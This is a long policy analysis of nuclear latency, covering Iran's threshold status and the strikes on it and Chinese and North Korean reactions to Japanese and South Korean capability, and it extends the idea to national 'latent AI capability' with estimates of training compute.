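| Item | Last firm information | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched to 60 percent | 440.9 kilograms on June 13, 2025 | Amount, form and location unverified |
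| The three enrichment plants operating in June 2025 | Running until the strikes | Destroyed or badly damaged, with no inspection since |
| Isfahan enrichment plant | Declared on June 12, 2025 | Never inspected, exact location unknown to the IAEA |
| Bushehr power station | Inspected in September 2026 | Running on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 percent |

The enrichment plant at Isfahan worries the IAEA most. Diplomats believe the plant is in a network of tunnels there, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but the agency does not know whether it is intact or contains any nuclear material. Iran is also thought to store much of its enriched uranium in the tunnels. In November the agency reported regular vehicle traffic at the tunnel entrance, and Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) infers that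 inspectors fear Iran is moving uranium toward the plant.

This makes breakout time almost impossible to estimate. Before the strikes, the United States could estimate it at less than a week because inspectors had weighed the uranium and counted the centrifuges installed at the declared plants. Iran almost certainly needs longer now. But if the uranium survived and the Isfahan plant works, it might need much less time than the damage elsewhere suggests.

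Iran told the IAEA in November that it could not discuss inspections while President Trump was threatening to bomb its nuclear sites again. It also objected to an American offer of up to $20 million for information about the program, and asked the agency to keep what it learned confidential. The United States, Britain, France and Germany answered that nothing technical prevented inspectors from returning. Iran has reason to hide its uranium from countries that might bomb it, but hiding it also leads those countries to suspect that Iran is building a weapon.

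By early December, Iran and the United States were not holding serious talks. Ravid (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Iran wanted the United States to lift sanctions and end its naval blockade before any meeting, and that Trump would not decide what to do next until the new year. According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Qatar had proposed an interim deal. Under the proposal, Washington would lift the blockade and release some Iranian money, and inspectors would return to the bombed sites. Talks on the nuclear program would come only afterward.

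### The case that latency failed

*What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (Brewer, 2026) examines the fighting in the Middle East from 2023 to mid-2025, the first regional conflict in which Iran was a threshold state. Brewer finds that Iran's nuclear capability did not deter major attacks, and that the country became less secure as the capability grew. In an interview about the study (*Iran's Nuclear Tightrope*, Texas National Security Review, 2026), he says he is confident that no country will see Iran as a successful case to copy.

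Fuhrmann's theory helps explain the failure. In April 2025, two months before the first attack, he warned that some Israeli and American officials believed Iran was determined to build a bomb, a belief that ruled out deterrence by proliferation and made a preventive attack more likely.

Deterrence by delayed attack also failed. The first war, in 2025, lasted twelve days, while the shortest American estimate of the time Iran needed to finish a weapon was several months. The second, in 2026, lasted more than three months, but Iran had lost its main enrichment plants before it began. Iran was probably no longer at the threshold by then, so the second war is a weaker test of latent deterrence than the first.

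Doubt about whether Iran already had a bomb did not protect it either. In March 2025 the US director of national intelligence told Congress that Iran was not building one. Israel disagreed about where the program was heading, but neither Israel nor the United States seems to have expected nuclear retaliation. Both could be fairly sure that Iran had no bomb yet while fearing that it soon would, which is about the worst combination for a country relying on latency.

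Fuhrmann was too hopeful in thinking that Iran might persuade attackers that its program would survive a first strike. Some of the program may well have survived, but that prospect did not stop Israel or the United States from attacking. They may have thought that delaying the program by a few years was worthwhile, or that they could bomb Iran again.

Latency may still have delayed the attack. Levite and Dalton point out that Israel held back for years after Iran passed the 20 percent enrichment level that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had publicly treated as a red line in 2012. One reason was the fear that bombing would push Iran into building a weapon, and latent deterrence depends on that fear. But Israel also had to consider Iran's missiles and Hezbollah, the armed group in Lebanon that Iran supported. The NUS Middle East Institute's *The Fallout from the Failure of Israeli and Iranian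 Deterrence* describes how that protection weakened. Israel badly damaged Hezbollah in 2024, and that December the Syrian government fell, cutting an important supply route to Lebanon. Israel attacked Iran six months later. Iran had been enriching to 60 percent since 2021, so the weakening of its conventional protection explains the timing better than its enrichment level does.

### The case that hostility mattered more

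Japan holds more than a thousand significant quantities of plutonium at home, about a hundred times as many as Iran had in enriched uranium, yet no country has bombed Japan's stockpile. The amount of material alone therefore cannot explain why Israel and the United States attacked Iran.

Iran met the conditions that Fuhrmann found in earlier preventive attacks. It had an authoritarian government and a long history of violence with Israel, including direct exchanges of missiles and air strikes in 2024. Israeli leaders also expected a nuclear-armed Iran to behave more aggressively. Levite and Dalton think Iran may already have been using its threshold status as cover for lower-level attacks, expecting its enemies to be afraid to retaliate too strongly. A country that uses latency this way gives its rivals a reason to remove it, whereas Japan has used its latency to support an alliance and a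 status quo that it likes.

Distrust then made each technical step look worse. Iran had hidden its enrichment plant at Natanz until 2002, had once worked on nuclear weapons, and was enriching uranium to 60 percent with no clear civilian use for it. Levite and Dalton write that Israel attacked only after apparently concluding that Iran was moving beyond the threshold. American intelligence agencies were less convinced. Restoring cameras and giving inspectors full access might have narrowed the disagreement.

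Iran's own experience after the 2015 deal offers a rough comparison. Iran and Israel were still enemies, and Iran still had centrifuges, but it accepted unusually close inspection and neither Israel nor the United States bombed its nuclear sites. The deal also cut Iran's uranium stock and lengthened its breakout time, so it is impossible to tell how much of the absence of attacks was due to openness and how much to reduced capability.

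Lost transparency is also a weaker explanation for the attack than it seems. Israel struck while Iran was negotiating with the United States, on the day inspectors were due to visit the new plant. Inspectors lost access to the enrichment plants because of the attack, so the loss of access cannot have caused the attack, although it probably contributed to the second war.

The two explanations are fairly compatible. Hostility made Israel see Iran's capability as a danger, and the capability made the danger seem urgent. There would have been little reason to attack without the hostility, as the example of Japan shows, and Israel would have had a much weaker case for striking in June 2025 without the 60 percent uranium. For other countries too, latency is poor protection against an enemy that already expects the worst and can win quickly. This is little reason to expect the United States to bomb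 an ally. It is more relevant to a latent country with a hostile and much stronger neighbor, which would not necessarily trust that country just because Washington did.

### What other governments may conclude

Levite and Dalton expect governments to draw different lessons. Some, including Iran's, may decide that only finished weapons will protect them. Iranian leaders can compare what happened to Iran, Iraq, Libya and Ukraine with what happened to North Korea, which built the bomb and has not been invaded. Other governments may decide that approaching the threshold is too costly and dangerous. Levite and Dalton also think several states could follow Iran's path while trying to avoid its mistakes, which is hard to reconcile with Brewer's view that nobody will want to copy it.

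After the first war, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why Israel's security doctrine won't help it achieve strategic stability* (2025) warned that officials in Tehran might come to see staying at the nuclear threshold for so long as a strategic mistake. Zimmt reports that the two attacks have strengthened calls in Iran to rethink its nuclear doctrine. The second attack also killed Khamenei, who had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons. Officially, Iran still intends to keep its nuclear capability without building a bomb, and it says it will resume full inspections when conditions allow.

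Zimmt advises Israel and the United States to convince Tehran that trying to build a bomb would endanger the government's survival. But that threat has the same weakness as Iran's own. It gives Iranian leaders a reason to hold back only if they believe doing so will keep them safe, and the United States and Israel have now attacked twice while Iran had no bomb.

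## How China and North Korea react to Japanese and South Korean nuclear capability

The United States accepted Japan's plutonium because it trusted Japan, but China and North Korea were not bound by that decision. Since November 2025, both governments have accused Japan of preparing to build nuclear weapons. North Korea has accused South Korea of the same, and China has restricted trade with Japan. Over those months, Japanese politicians began to talk openly about loosening a nuclear policy that earlier governments had routinely reaffirmed, though the country's nuclear plants barely changed.

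### What changed in Tokyo

The dispute is about the three non-nuclear principles that Prime Minister Sato announced in 1967. Parliament endorsed them in 1971, but they are not law. The debate in Tokyo is mostly about the third principle, which bans bringing nuclear weapons into Japan and concerns American weapons rather than Japanese ones. Japan did not keep this ban strictly even during the Cold War. Lu (2026), in *Revising the Three Non-Nuclear Principles*, a column for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, cites a Japanese Foreign Ministry panel that found a secret agreement allowing nuclear-armed American ships to call at Japanese ports.

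Sanae Takaichi became Japan's prime minister in October 2025. She had long wanted to revise the third of the country's non-nuclear principles, which bars nuclear weapons from being brought into Japan. On November 11 she told parliament that she could not confirm that the principles would stay unchanged in a coming revision of security policy. In December an unnamed senior official in her office said that Japan should have nuclear weapons.

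Takaichi's government has sent mixed signals since then. She restated Japan's commitment to the three non-nuclear principles in February 2026, and Japanese delegates repeated it at the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference that spring. But from July her defense minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, repeatedly said that Japan should discuss nuclear policy "without taboo". On October 14 Takaichi told parliament that Japan still upheld the principles but that there was "still room for discussion" about their wording in the new security documents, according to Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026).

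Under the current National Security Strategy, the most important of the documents, Japan's policy of observing the principles will not change. Xinhua's *Japan mulls allowing nuclear weapons entry in emergencies in security policy review* (2026) relays a report by the Japanese news agency Kyodo that the government was leaning toward keeping the principles but allowing nuclear weapons into Japan in an emergency. The government is also considering removing a reference to the principles from its arms export rules, a change that has raised doubts even within the ruling party, according to Xinhua's *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms export document* (2026).

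The government planned to finish the revised documents by the end of 2026 but had not published them by December 5. It was not yet certain that they would include the exception. China News Service (2026), citing Japanese media, reported that several members of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party had urged caution about it at a meeting on December 1.

Such an exception would not by itself bring Japan closer to having its own bomb, because the United States would own and control the weapons.

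### The Chinese case against Japan

China complained about Japan's plutonium before Takaichi's government took office. In February 2014 China's Foreign Ministry urged Japan to return weapons-grade plutonium that it had received for research decades earlier. Japan returned it in 2016. In October 2015 the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association published a study of Japan's nuclear materials, and China's disarmament ambassador raised the subject at the United Nations.

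Both complaints came when relations were strained. In December 2013 Prime Minister Shinzo Abe had visited the Yasukuni Shrine, which honors convicted war criminals among Japan's war dead. In September 2015 the Japanese parliament had passed laws that let the armed forces fight alongside allies in some circumstances.

The same association addressed the subject again on January 8, 2026, in a report written with the China Institute of Nuclear Industry Strategy. *Report issues red alert over Japanese nuclear ambitions* (Zhang, 2026) describes its ten recommendations, which included stronger IAEA checks on Japan and a discussion at the treaty's review conference. The association's secretary-general, Dai Huaicheng, argued that the remarks by Takaichi and the unnamed official were not personal views. He thought Japanese officials were testing how other countries would react, according to *China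 accuses Japan of rising nuclear ambitions under its right-leaning government* (Ng, 2026).

In April the Chinese government took up several of these recommendations in its working paper for the review conference. In the paper, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs argued that Japan had the desire and the means to build nuclear weapons. It cited three pieces of evidence for the desire: Japan's secret nuclear research during the Second World War, the remarks of November and December 2025, and a 2013 book in which a retired air force chief laid out a twenty-year plan for a Japanese arsenal. The ministry pointed to the plutonium stock as evidence of the means, and concluded that Japan was "only inches away from crossing the nuclear threshold".

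The ministry was wrong to write that Japan owns an operational reprocessing plant and consistently makes plutonium, because the Tokai plant has closed and Rokkasho has not opened. A retired general's book is also poor evidence of what a government intends. However, Japan's own figures confirm the complaint that it holds far more plutonium than it can use.

The ministry also based a legal argument on the Allied declarations of 1943 and 1945, which barred a defeated Japan from keeping industries that would enable it to rearm for war. Read literally, those terms would forbid nuclear latency as well as weapons. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which China also invokes against Japan, recognizes every member's right to peaceful nuclear technology.

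The ministry asked the conference for six things:

1. to treat Japan's "dangerous inclination" toward nuclear weapons as an important subject for discussion
2. to urge Japan to reaffirm the treaty and the three principles, and to renounce nuclear weapons, nuclear submarines and the hosting of other countries' weapons
3. to call for a timetable for closing the gap between Japan's supply of plutonium and its demand
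4. to ask the IAEA to inspect Japan more intensively and more often
5. to call on other countries to be cautious about nuclear energy cooperation with Japan
6. to press Japan over the release of treated water from the Fukushima power station into the sea

The ministry's most unusual request was for the IAEA to consider a state's "words and actions" when deciding how closely to inspect it. Extra visits would give earlier warning of a diversion, but Japan's reprocessing plants are idle. Such a rule would also let governments demand more inspections of a rival whenever one of its politicians said something provocative.

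The conference adopted none of the six requests and ended without an agreed text. In June the IAEA again concluded that all nuclear material in Japan remained in peaceful use.

Chinese officials kept warning Japan through the summer and fall. In July a Foreign Ministry spokesman said Japan would "pay a heavy price" if it let in an ally's nuclear weapons (China Military, *Japan to pay heavy price for wrong judgments on nuclear issues*, 2026). In August he told Japanese leaders to "stop playing with fire" and cited a Japanese survey in which 76 percent of respondents wanted to keep the three non-nuclear principles (Xinhua, *China urges Japanese authorities to stop playing with fire*, 2026). After Koizumi called for a debate without taboo, another spokesman said Japan was not free to discuss having nuclear weapons because the treaty forbade it. But he also acknowledged that Japan had reaffirmed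 the principles in February and several times at the review conference (Xinhua, *Japan should be urged to abide by Three Non-Nuclear Principles*, 2026).

Japan has mostly replied that its policy has not changed. *Asia's nuclear arms race stops being hypothetical* (Aris, 2026) reports that its chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, has restated the commitment to the principles and to a world without nuclear weapons. Koizumi was blunter in October, saying that China, which has both nuclear weapons and strategic bombers, was criticizing a country that has neither. According to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams Japan's growing nuclear ambitions after Takaichi hints at exceptions* (2026), the Chinese spokeswoman answered that Japan had lost the Second World War and had joined the treaty as a non-nuclear state.

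Much of this exchange conflates letting American nuclear weapons into Japan with building Japanese ones. Hosting American weapons could make a Japanese weapon less likely by strengthening the American guarantee. Lu argues that hosting would instead give Japan operational experience and technical knowledge, and so activate its "latent nuclear weapons capability". But handling a finished weapon under American guard teaches people very little about how to design one, and the European record gives little support to Lu's argument. Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands have hosted American bombs for decades, and some of their pilots train to drop them, but none has built its own.

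### What China did

China's first measures followed a remark Takaichi made about Taiwan on November 7, 2025, four days before her answer about the principles. She told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could lead Japan to use its armed forces if the attack threatened Japan's survival. China, which claims Taiwan as its territory, demanded that she retract the remark, but she has not. Soon afterward, China advised its citizens not to travel to Japan, according to *Why Xi's brief APEC handshake with Takaichi reflects a frozen China-Japan relationship* (Ganglani, 2026).

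| Date | Measure | Reason the Chinese authorities gave |
|---|---|---|
| January 6, 2026 | Ban on exporting dual-use items for Japanese military purposes | Takaichi's remarks on Taiwan, with a mention of non-proliferation duties |
| January 7, 2026 | Anti-dumping investigation of a Japanese chipmaking chemical | A Chinese company's complaint about unfairly low prices |
| February 24, 2026 | Dual-use exports to 20 Japanese entities banned, 20 more put on a watch list | "Remilitarization" and attempts to possess nuclear weapons |
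| June 29, 2026 | Another 20 entities banned and 20 put on the watch list | The rise of "neo-militarism" |

Dual-use items are goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, including some rare-earth magnets. China's Ministry of Commerce, MOFCOM (2026), began its explanation of the January ban with Taiwan and mentioned non-proliferation only as one of several international obligations. The stated aim had changed by February, when MOFCOM (2026) said the new lists were meant to curb Japan's remilitarization and its attempts to possess nuclear weapons.

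Taiwan remained an issue, however. *Export curbs issued against Japanese entities with military connections* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese state media report, described the February lists as a signal to Japan to withdraw the remarks on Taiwan and give up its nuclear ambitions. In June, MOFCOM (2026) referred back to the nuclear aim of the February lists but cited Japan's deployment of offensive weapons and its missile launches overseas as the reasons for the new lists. In October, the Foreign Ministry again gave nuclear weapons as one reason for the controls, according to *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions* (Global Times, 2026).

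The choice of targets also suggests a broader purpose than stopping Japan from building a bomb. The entities the ministry named include a Mitsubishi shipbuilder, Subaru and a defense research institute. None of them separates plutonium or enriches uranium. China had also used rare earths against Japan in 2010, during a crisis over disputed islands that did not involve nuclear weapons.

Japan's vice foreign minister demanded that China withdraw the January ban, and the Chinese ambassador refused. Takaichi complained that the controls applied only to Japan and were inconsistent with international practice, according to China Daily's *China's export control to Japan legitimate, reasonable, lawful* (2026). China maintains that civilian trade is unaffected, but Japanese business groups say civilian companies have had trouble buying rare earths, according to a reporter's question to the Chinese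 spokesman in Global Times' *Law-abiding and trustworthy Japanese entities have no need to worry* (2026).

### North Korea's statements about Japan and South Korea

North Korea objects to other countries' nuclear capability, although it has little standing to object on principle after leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and building its own nuclear weapons. Its complaints about South Korea are closer to a reaction to latency itself than China's complaints about Japan are.

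The United States approved South Korean nuclear-powered submarines in a joint statement in November 2025. Four days later, North Korea's state news agency, KCNA, warned that the submarines would set off a "nuclear domino" effect. The South Korean presidential office replied that it had no hostile intent, and President Lee Jae-myung had already said that the submarines would carry conventional weapons.

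The following May, South Korea announced a program to build nuclear-powered submarines by the mid-2030s. On August 12, a senior North Korean diplomat, Jang Kum-chol, accused South Korea of using the submarines to escape limits on enrichment and reprocessing and clear the way for "a leap forward to nuclear armament", according to Prokerala's *North Korea vows to secure 'unparalleled' retaliatory capability* (2026). The South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo (2026) interpreted the statement as an attempt to keep South Korea from gaining a potential nuclear capability.

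Jang's claim that the submarine program is a plan to build nuclear weapons goes well beyond the evidence. His concern about the fuel has some basis, because South Korea wants to enrich uranium and some of its politicians openly want the option of building a bomb. But the government could want enrichment to fuel its many power reactors and the submarines themselves.

North Korea's accusations against Japan are vaguer. On August 5 Kim Yo Jong, the sister of leader Kim Jong Un, said that Japan's rearmament would lead North Korea to prepare "additional military options", according to CNA's *North Korea warns of 'military options' over Japan rearmament* (2026). In October the state news agency KCNA called Japanese nuclear-powered submarines, which Japan is only discussing, a stepping-stone to nuclear weapons, according to Xinhua's *Japan's attempt to acquire nuclear-powered submarines aims at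 possession of nuclear weapons* (2026). In November KCNA described the proposed exception to Japan's Three Non-Nuclear Principles in almost the same way, according to Xinhua's *DPRK condemns Japan's proposed exception to Three Non-Nuclear Principles* (2026).

North Korean officials also blame the United States. In September an American naval official said that South Korea needed a clear military reason for nuclear-powered submarines and should not treat them as a status symbol. He was more favorable to Japan's interest in them. The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams US over S. Korea, Japan's nuclear submarine push* (2026) reports that KCNA then accused Washington of spreading nuclear technology and concluded that North Korea had to strengthen its own arsenal without delay. Later that month the North Korean Foreign Ministry called American approval of the South Korean submarine "a dangerous development",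 according to AsiaOne's *North Korea says US approval for South Korea's nuclear submarine increases regional* (2026).

Clear North Korean reactions to these programs are hard to find. *Fired from 3,000-Ton 'Tactical Nuclear Attack Submarine'* (Kim, 2026) reports that in mid-October North Korea released photographs of a missile launch from what it calls a tactical nuclear attack submarine. But it had unveiled a submarine it described that way in September 2023, two years before the United States approved South Korea's submarine. Kim (2026) thought the launch might be an attempt to exploit disagreements between South Korea and the United States. North Korea is also building a nuclear-powered submarine, which Kim Jong Un set as a goal in January 2021. The allied plans give North Korea a convenient justification for work it had already begun.

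### Capability, intent or the quarrel over Taiwan

Japan's nuclear capability cannot explain why China acted when it did. Japan's plutonium stock has hardly changed in two decades. In 2018 it was slightly larger than it is now, but China imposed no trade restrictions over it. Relations were improving that year, and Abe visited Beijing in October.

It is harder to tell whether China was reacting to Japan's nuclear intentions or to the quarrel over Taiwan, because Takaichi made her two remarks in the same week. Most of the evidence on China's economic measures points to Taiwan. China advised against travel before anyone in Takaichi's office had called for a Japanese bomb, and the January export ban was officially a response to her Taiwan remarks. The dispute was still about Taiwan a year later. At a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November 2026, Takaichi and President Xi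 Jinping only shook hands and exchanged a few words. Japanese efforts to arrange a formal meeting had failed, and Kyodo linked the difficulty to Taiwan, according to Li (2026), in *Japan's reported outreach push at APEC while refusing to correct mistakes*.

Japan's nuclear remarks better explain what Chinese officials said. The two institutes and the working paper quoted them, and the Foreign Ministry usually responded to a new remark within days. The ministry holds a press briefing every working day, and reporters ask about whatever is in the news, so the speed of its responses is weak evidence of alarm. But the remarks clearly gave China material it had lacked, because Japan's large plutonium stock looks more suspicious when its government will not promise to keep its nuclear policy.

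South Korea took a larger step toward nuclear capability than Japan did in the same period, by obtaining American support for submarines and a path to enrichment. If capability mattered most to China, South Korea should have faced at least as much pressure as Japan. Yet China's first response to the submarine deal was a mild request that South Korea and the United States respect their non-proliferation obligations. A Stanford specialist on Japanese foreign policy told Ganglani that China goes out of its way to treat President Lee and the South Koreans far more warmly than Takaichi. South Korea is further from a bomb than Japan, which may account for some of the difference, but it has also avoided a comparable quarrel with China over Taiwan.

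The test gives a different result for North Korea. Its hostility to South Korea hardly varies from year to year, so hostility cannot explain the timing of its complaints. Its statements in November 2025 and in August and September 2026 followed actual steps in the submarine program. Even so, the timing links them only loosely to the program, because North Korea usually issues threats in August, when American and South Korean forces hold their annual exercises.

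Public accusations are a poor guide to what leaders believe. China gains by portraying Japan as dangerous, since this may isolate Takaichi abroad and embarrass her at home, where most people want to keep Japan's non-nuclear principles. If Chinese leaders thought Japan was very close to having a bomb and determined to build one, they would have reason to do much more than restrict exports to some companies. Instead, they let Takaichi attend a summit in Shenzhen, and China remained one of Japan's largest trading partners. They may worry about the direction of Japanese policy without expecting a bomb soon.

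There is also no sign that Japan's latency made China more cautious in this dispute, the worst between the two countries in years. China openly pressured Japan while describing it as almost a nuclear power, and Japan's plutonium gave China something else to complain about. This does not refute Fuhrmann's theory, which predicts that latency deters mainly when a country's survival is at stake, because a shortage of yttrium is not a plausible reason for a government to build nuclear weapons.

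### Chips

In January 2026, the day after the export ban, China began investigating whether Japanese companies were selling dichlorosilane, a chemical used to make chips, at unfairly low prices. Ng reports that a Chinese company had asked for the investigation, although the timing made it look like part of the campaign against Japan. China had also objected in 2023, when Japan restricted exports of chipmaking machines.

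These disputes are about what China can buy and what its own companies can sell, so they provide very little evidence of how China or North Korea would react if Japan or South Korea tried to build a frontier AI model. China could base its complaint about plutonium on a treaty and on figures that Japan itself publishes. A government worried about a neighbor's AI program would have neither, and would have to rely on its spies or on what the neighbor's politicians said.

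## What latent AI capability consists of, and how fast it could be used

Ward-Jackson and McBride applied the idea of latency to AI in May 2026, seeking a middle course between two policies for Europe. Some people want Europe to build a full set of its own digital technologies. Others, such as the economist Luis Garicano, want it to adopt AI quickly and accept that it will not compete at the frontier. The second policy makes economic sense, but it leaves Europe with nothing to fall back on if a supplier cuts it off. With AI latency, Europe would follow the second policy but also maintain a reserve.

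### The European proposal

The aim is only a "good enough" model in a crisis, and the plan has five elements:

1. a flagship program, in a permanent lab, that keeps adapting the leading open-weight models
2. shared computing centers and specialist datasets on European soil
3. people who know every stage of the work, from preparing data to safety
4. governments that buy some open-source products and practice switching between model suppliers
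5. an agreed trigger for turning these reserves into a full-scale effort

The flagship program would rely on fine-tuning (training an existing model further) and distillation (training one model on the output of a stronger one). Singapore already has a state-backed program of this kind, SEA-LION, which builds on Meta's LLaMA and Alibaba's Qwen models. Ward-Jackson and McBride do not expect all of Europe to join. They propose a coalition of willing countries, each with a national organization that can build and adapt models, such as the AI company Mistral in France.

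The trigger is the weakest part of the plan. Ward-Jackson and McBride suggest it could be a sudden export restriction, diverging regulations, or the loss of online access to models that critical sectors use. They want an equivalent of NATO's Article 5, under which an attack on one ally counts as an attack on all, and they warn of paralysis if members cannot agree on what counts as a crisis.

Agreeing to declare an emergency may be harder than the comparison with NATO suggests. NATO has invoked Article 5 only once, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when nobody could doubt that an attack had happened. But a supplier could cut off AI gradually, for example by releasing new models in Europe six months late. Washington could also exempt the countries it most wanted to please, which would then have little reason to declare an emergency. The permanent lab reduces this problem because it would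 keep adapting models whether or not anyone had declared one.

A fallback model would probably do little to deter a rival, because it would be weaker than the models the United States and China have. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that a lead in AI could undermine even nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's weapons surviving a first strike. If so, a country whose model was several months behind the best would be vulnerable.

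A model that trails the frontier can still be used to do damage. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model derived the attacks from security patches that had not yet reached users. But anyone can download an open-weight model, so a country gains little special leverage by having one ready.

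A fallback is more likely to deter the supplier. If losing access to American models would cause a few weeks of disruption instead of a lasting crisis, threatening to cut off access gives Washington less leverage, and it has less reason to make the threat.

### What a rapid push would need

| Input | How quickly a country could get more |
|---|---|
| Money | Quickly, if the country is rich |
| Open-weight models | Within hours, by downloading them |
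| Chips already in the country | Quickly, if the government takes them from other users |
| New or rented chips | Slowly in a shortage, and perhaps not at all under export controls |
| Power and data centers | Quickly if a site has spare capacity, otherwise in months or years |
| General data | Fairly quickly, since much of it is public |
| Specialist data | Slowly, because someone has to collect it and get permission to use it |
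| People who have trained large models | Slowly, because few exist and most already work for leading developers |

Chips are more available than the dominance of a few AI companies might suggest. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably used less than half. In principle, a country could rent some of the rest.

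Most of the world's AI compute is under American control. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 percent of it has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China, leaving roughly 18 percent for everyone else. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held around 71 percent of the total at the end of 2025. A country cut off by the US government cannot count on renting chips from companies that must obey that government. The chips that matter most are therefore those already on its own soil, preferably held by its own companies.

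NVIDIA, whose chips most developers use, fits 40,000 of its newest Rubin chips into a 100-megawatt data center, so a modest cluster of 10,000 would need about 25 megawatts. The largest data center Epoch AI knows of, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion. At the same rate per megawatt, a 25-megawatt site would cost about $800 million, or possibly much more with the newest chips. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could all afford such a site.

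Experienced people are harder to get. Training a large model takes months of decisions about data and settings, and some mistakes show up only after weeks of expensive computing. Much of the knowledge needed to make these decisions is tacit, which is why Ward-Jackson and McBride want Europe's best engineers to be working together before a crisis. South Korea's Project 890 had money and a president's backing, but its warhead team made little progress, and a hurried AI program could also make little progress despite similar support.

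Developers also use compute for a long period of experiments before the final training run. When Epoch AI compared the costs of experiments and final runs at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, it matched each period's research spending to models released a quarter later, because developers use research compute several months before a release. A country that has never built such a model would have to do much of this experimental work before its final run, or copy the results from others.

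### Ten thousand chips for ninety days

Developers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. The total for a training run is a simple product:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × fraction of peak achieved × seconds

Suppose a government has 10,000 Rubin chips and ninety days. The peak speed depends on precision, meaning how many bits the chip uses to store each number. With 8-bit numbers, Nvidia rates one Rubin chip at 17.5 petaflops for training, or 1.75 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. No training run reaches the peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Assume that this one achieves 30 percent. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so:

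10,000 × (1.75 × 10¹⁶) × 0.3 × 7,776,000 ≈ 4.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The largest publicly known training run is that of xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, which Epoch AI estimates used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The imaginary cluster would reach about four-fifths of that in 90 days and match it in 110. It would take about 15 days to match OpenAI's GPT-5, which Epoch AI puts at 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and about 31 hours to match Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released by the Chinese company Moonshot in January 2026. Epoch AI calls its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, but even a large error would not change the general picture.

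| Assumptions | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 10,000 chips, 8-bit, 30 percent of peak, 90 days | 4.1 × 10²⁶ |
| The same with 4-bit numbers | 8.2 × 10²⁶ |
| The same with 16-bit numbers | 9.3 × 10²⁵ |
| The same at 20 percent of peak | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |
| The same at 40 percent of peak | 5.4 × 10²⁶ |
| The same for 30 days | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |
| The same with 2,000 chips | 8.2 × 10²⁵ |
| The same with 40,000 chips, a 100-megawatt site | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |

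Of the technical assumptions, precision affects the result most. Going from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers multiplies the result almost ninefold but makes training less stable, and some steps still need higher precision. An inexperienced team would probably start with 16-bit numbers and accept a smaller total. It could make up for this with a longer run, as leading developers have done. Epoch AI finds that longer training times have contributed about a third of the growth in scale since 2018. But a longer run would finish later, when rivals had moved further ahead.

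Grok 4 may be an outdated yardstick. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would now be nearly ten times the size of Grok 4's, and developers could have passed that level without disclosing it. In September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* treated a run of 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027 as an open question. By the arithmetic above, a single 100-megawatt site could now complete a run of that size in about two months.

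There is also evidence that the best models need less compute than the trend suggests. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, Anthropic has said that most of its frontier models used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including training after the main run. The imaginary cluster could do that in 22 days. A commenter replied that the statement covers most, but not all, of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest ones may well have used more.

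If ten thousand chips are enough for a training run of this size, most rich countries are behind the frontier because they lack the earlier experiments, the data, and the people who know how to use both, not because they can't carry out the run itself. This is roughly the reverse of the nuclear case, where the hard part is getting the fissile material.

### A target that moves

A first atomic bomb is a fixed goal, but the AI frontier keeps moving, so a finished model falls behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index of test results to find when a closed model, one whose weights its developer keeps private, had first matched an open-weight model's score. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when the company published its weights on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, only because 29 days had passed. A government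 that stored a copy as a reserve would lose ground at the same rate until a better open-weight model came out.

AI chips also lose their value. A twenty-year-old stock of them would be almost worthless, whereas Japan's plutonium has lost little of its military potential in twenty years. Nvidia says that training a common type of large model takes a quarter as many Rubin chips as chips of the previous generation. The amount of new compute that industry adds is also doubling every nine months, so a country that buys chips once and stops will soon have a much smaller share of the world's total.

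A country that only wants insurance against losing a supplier needs a level of capability that hardly changes and gets cheaper to reach each year. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that this price is falling faster than that of any other transformative technology in history. But a country that wants to compete with a rival's cyberattackers or weapons designers has to keep up with the rival, and a three-month delay may be too long.

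### Running the model

Unlike a single nuclear bomb, which is a terrible weapon on its own, a single copy of an AI model can do only a limited amount of work. So the country also needs enough chips to run the model for everyone who depends on it.

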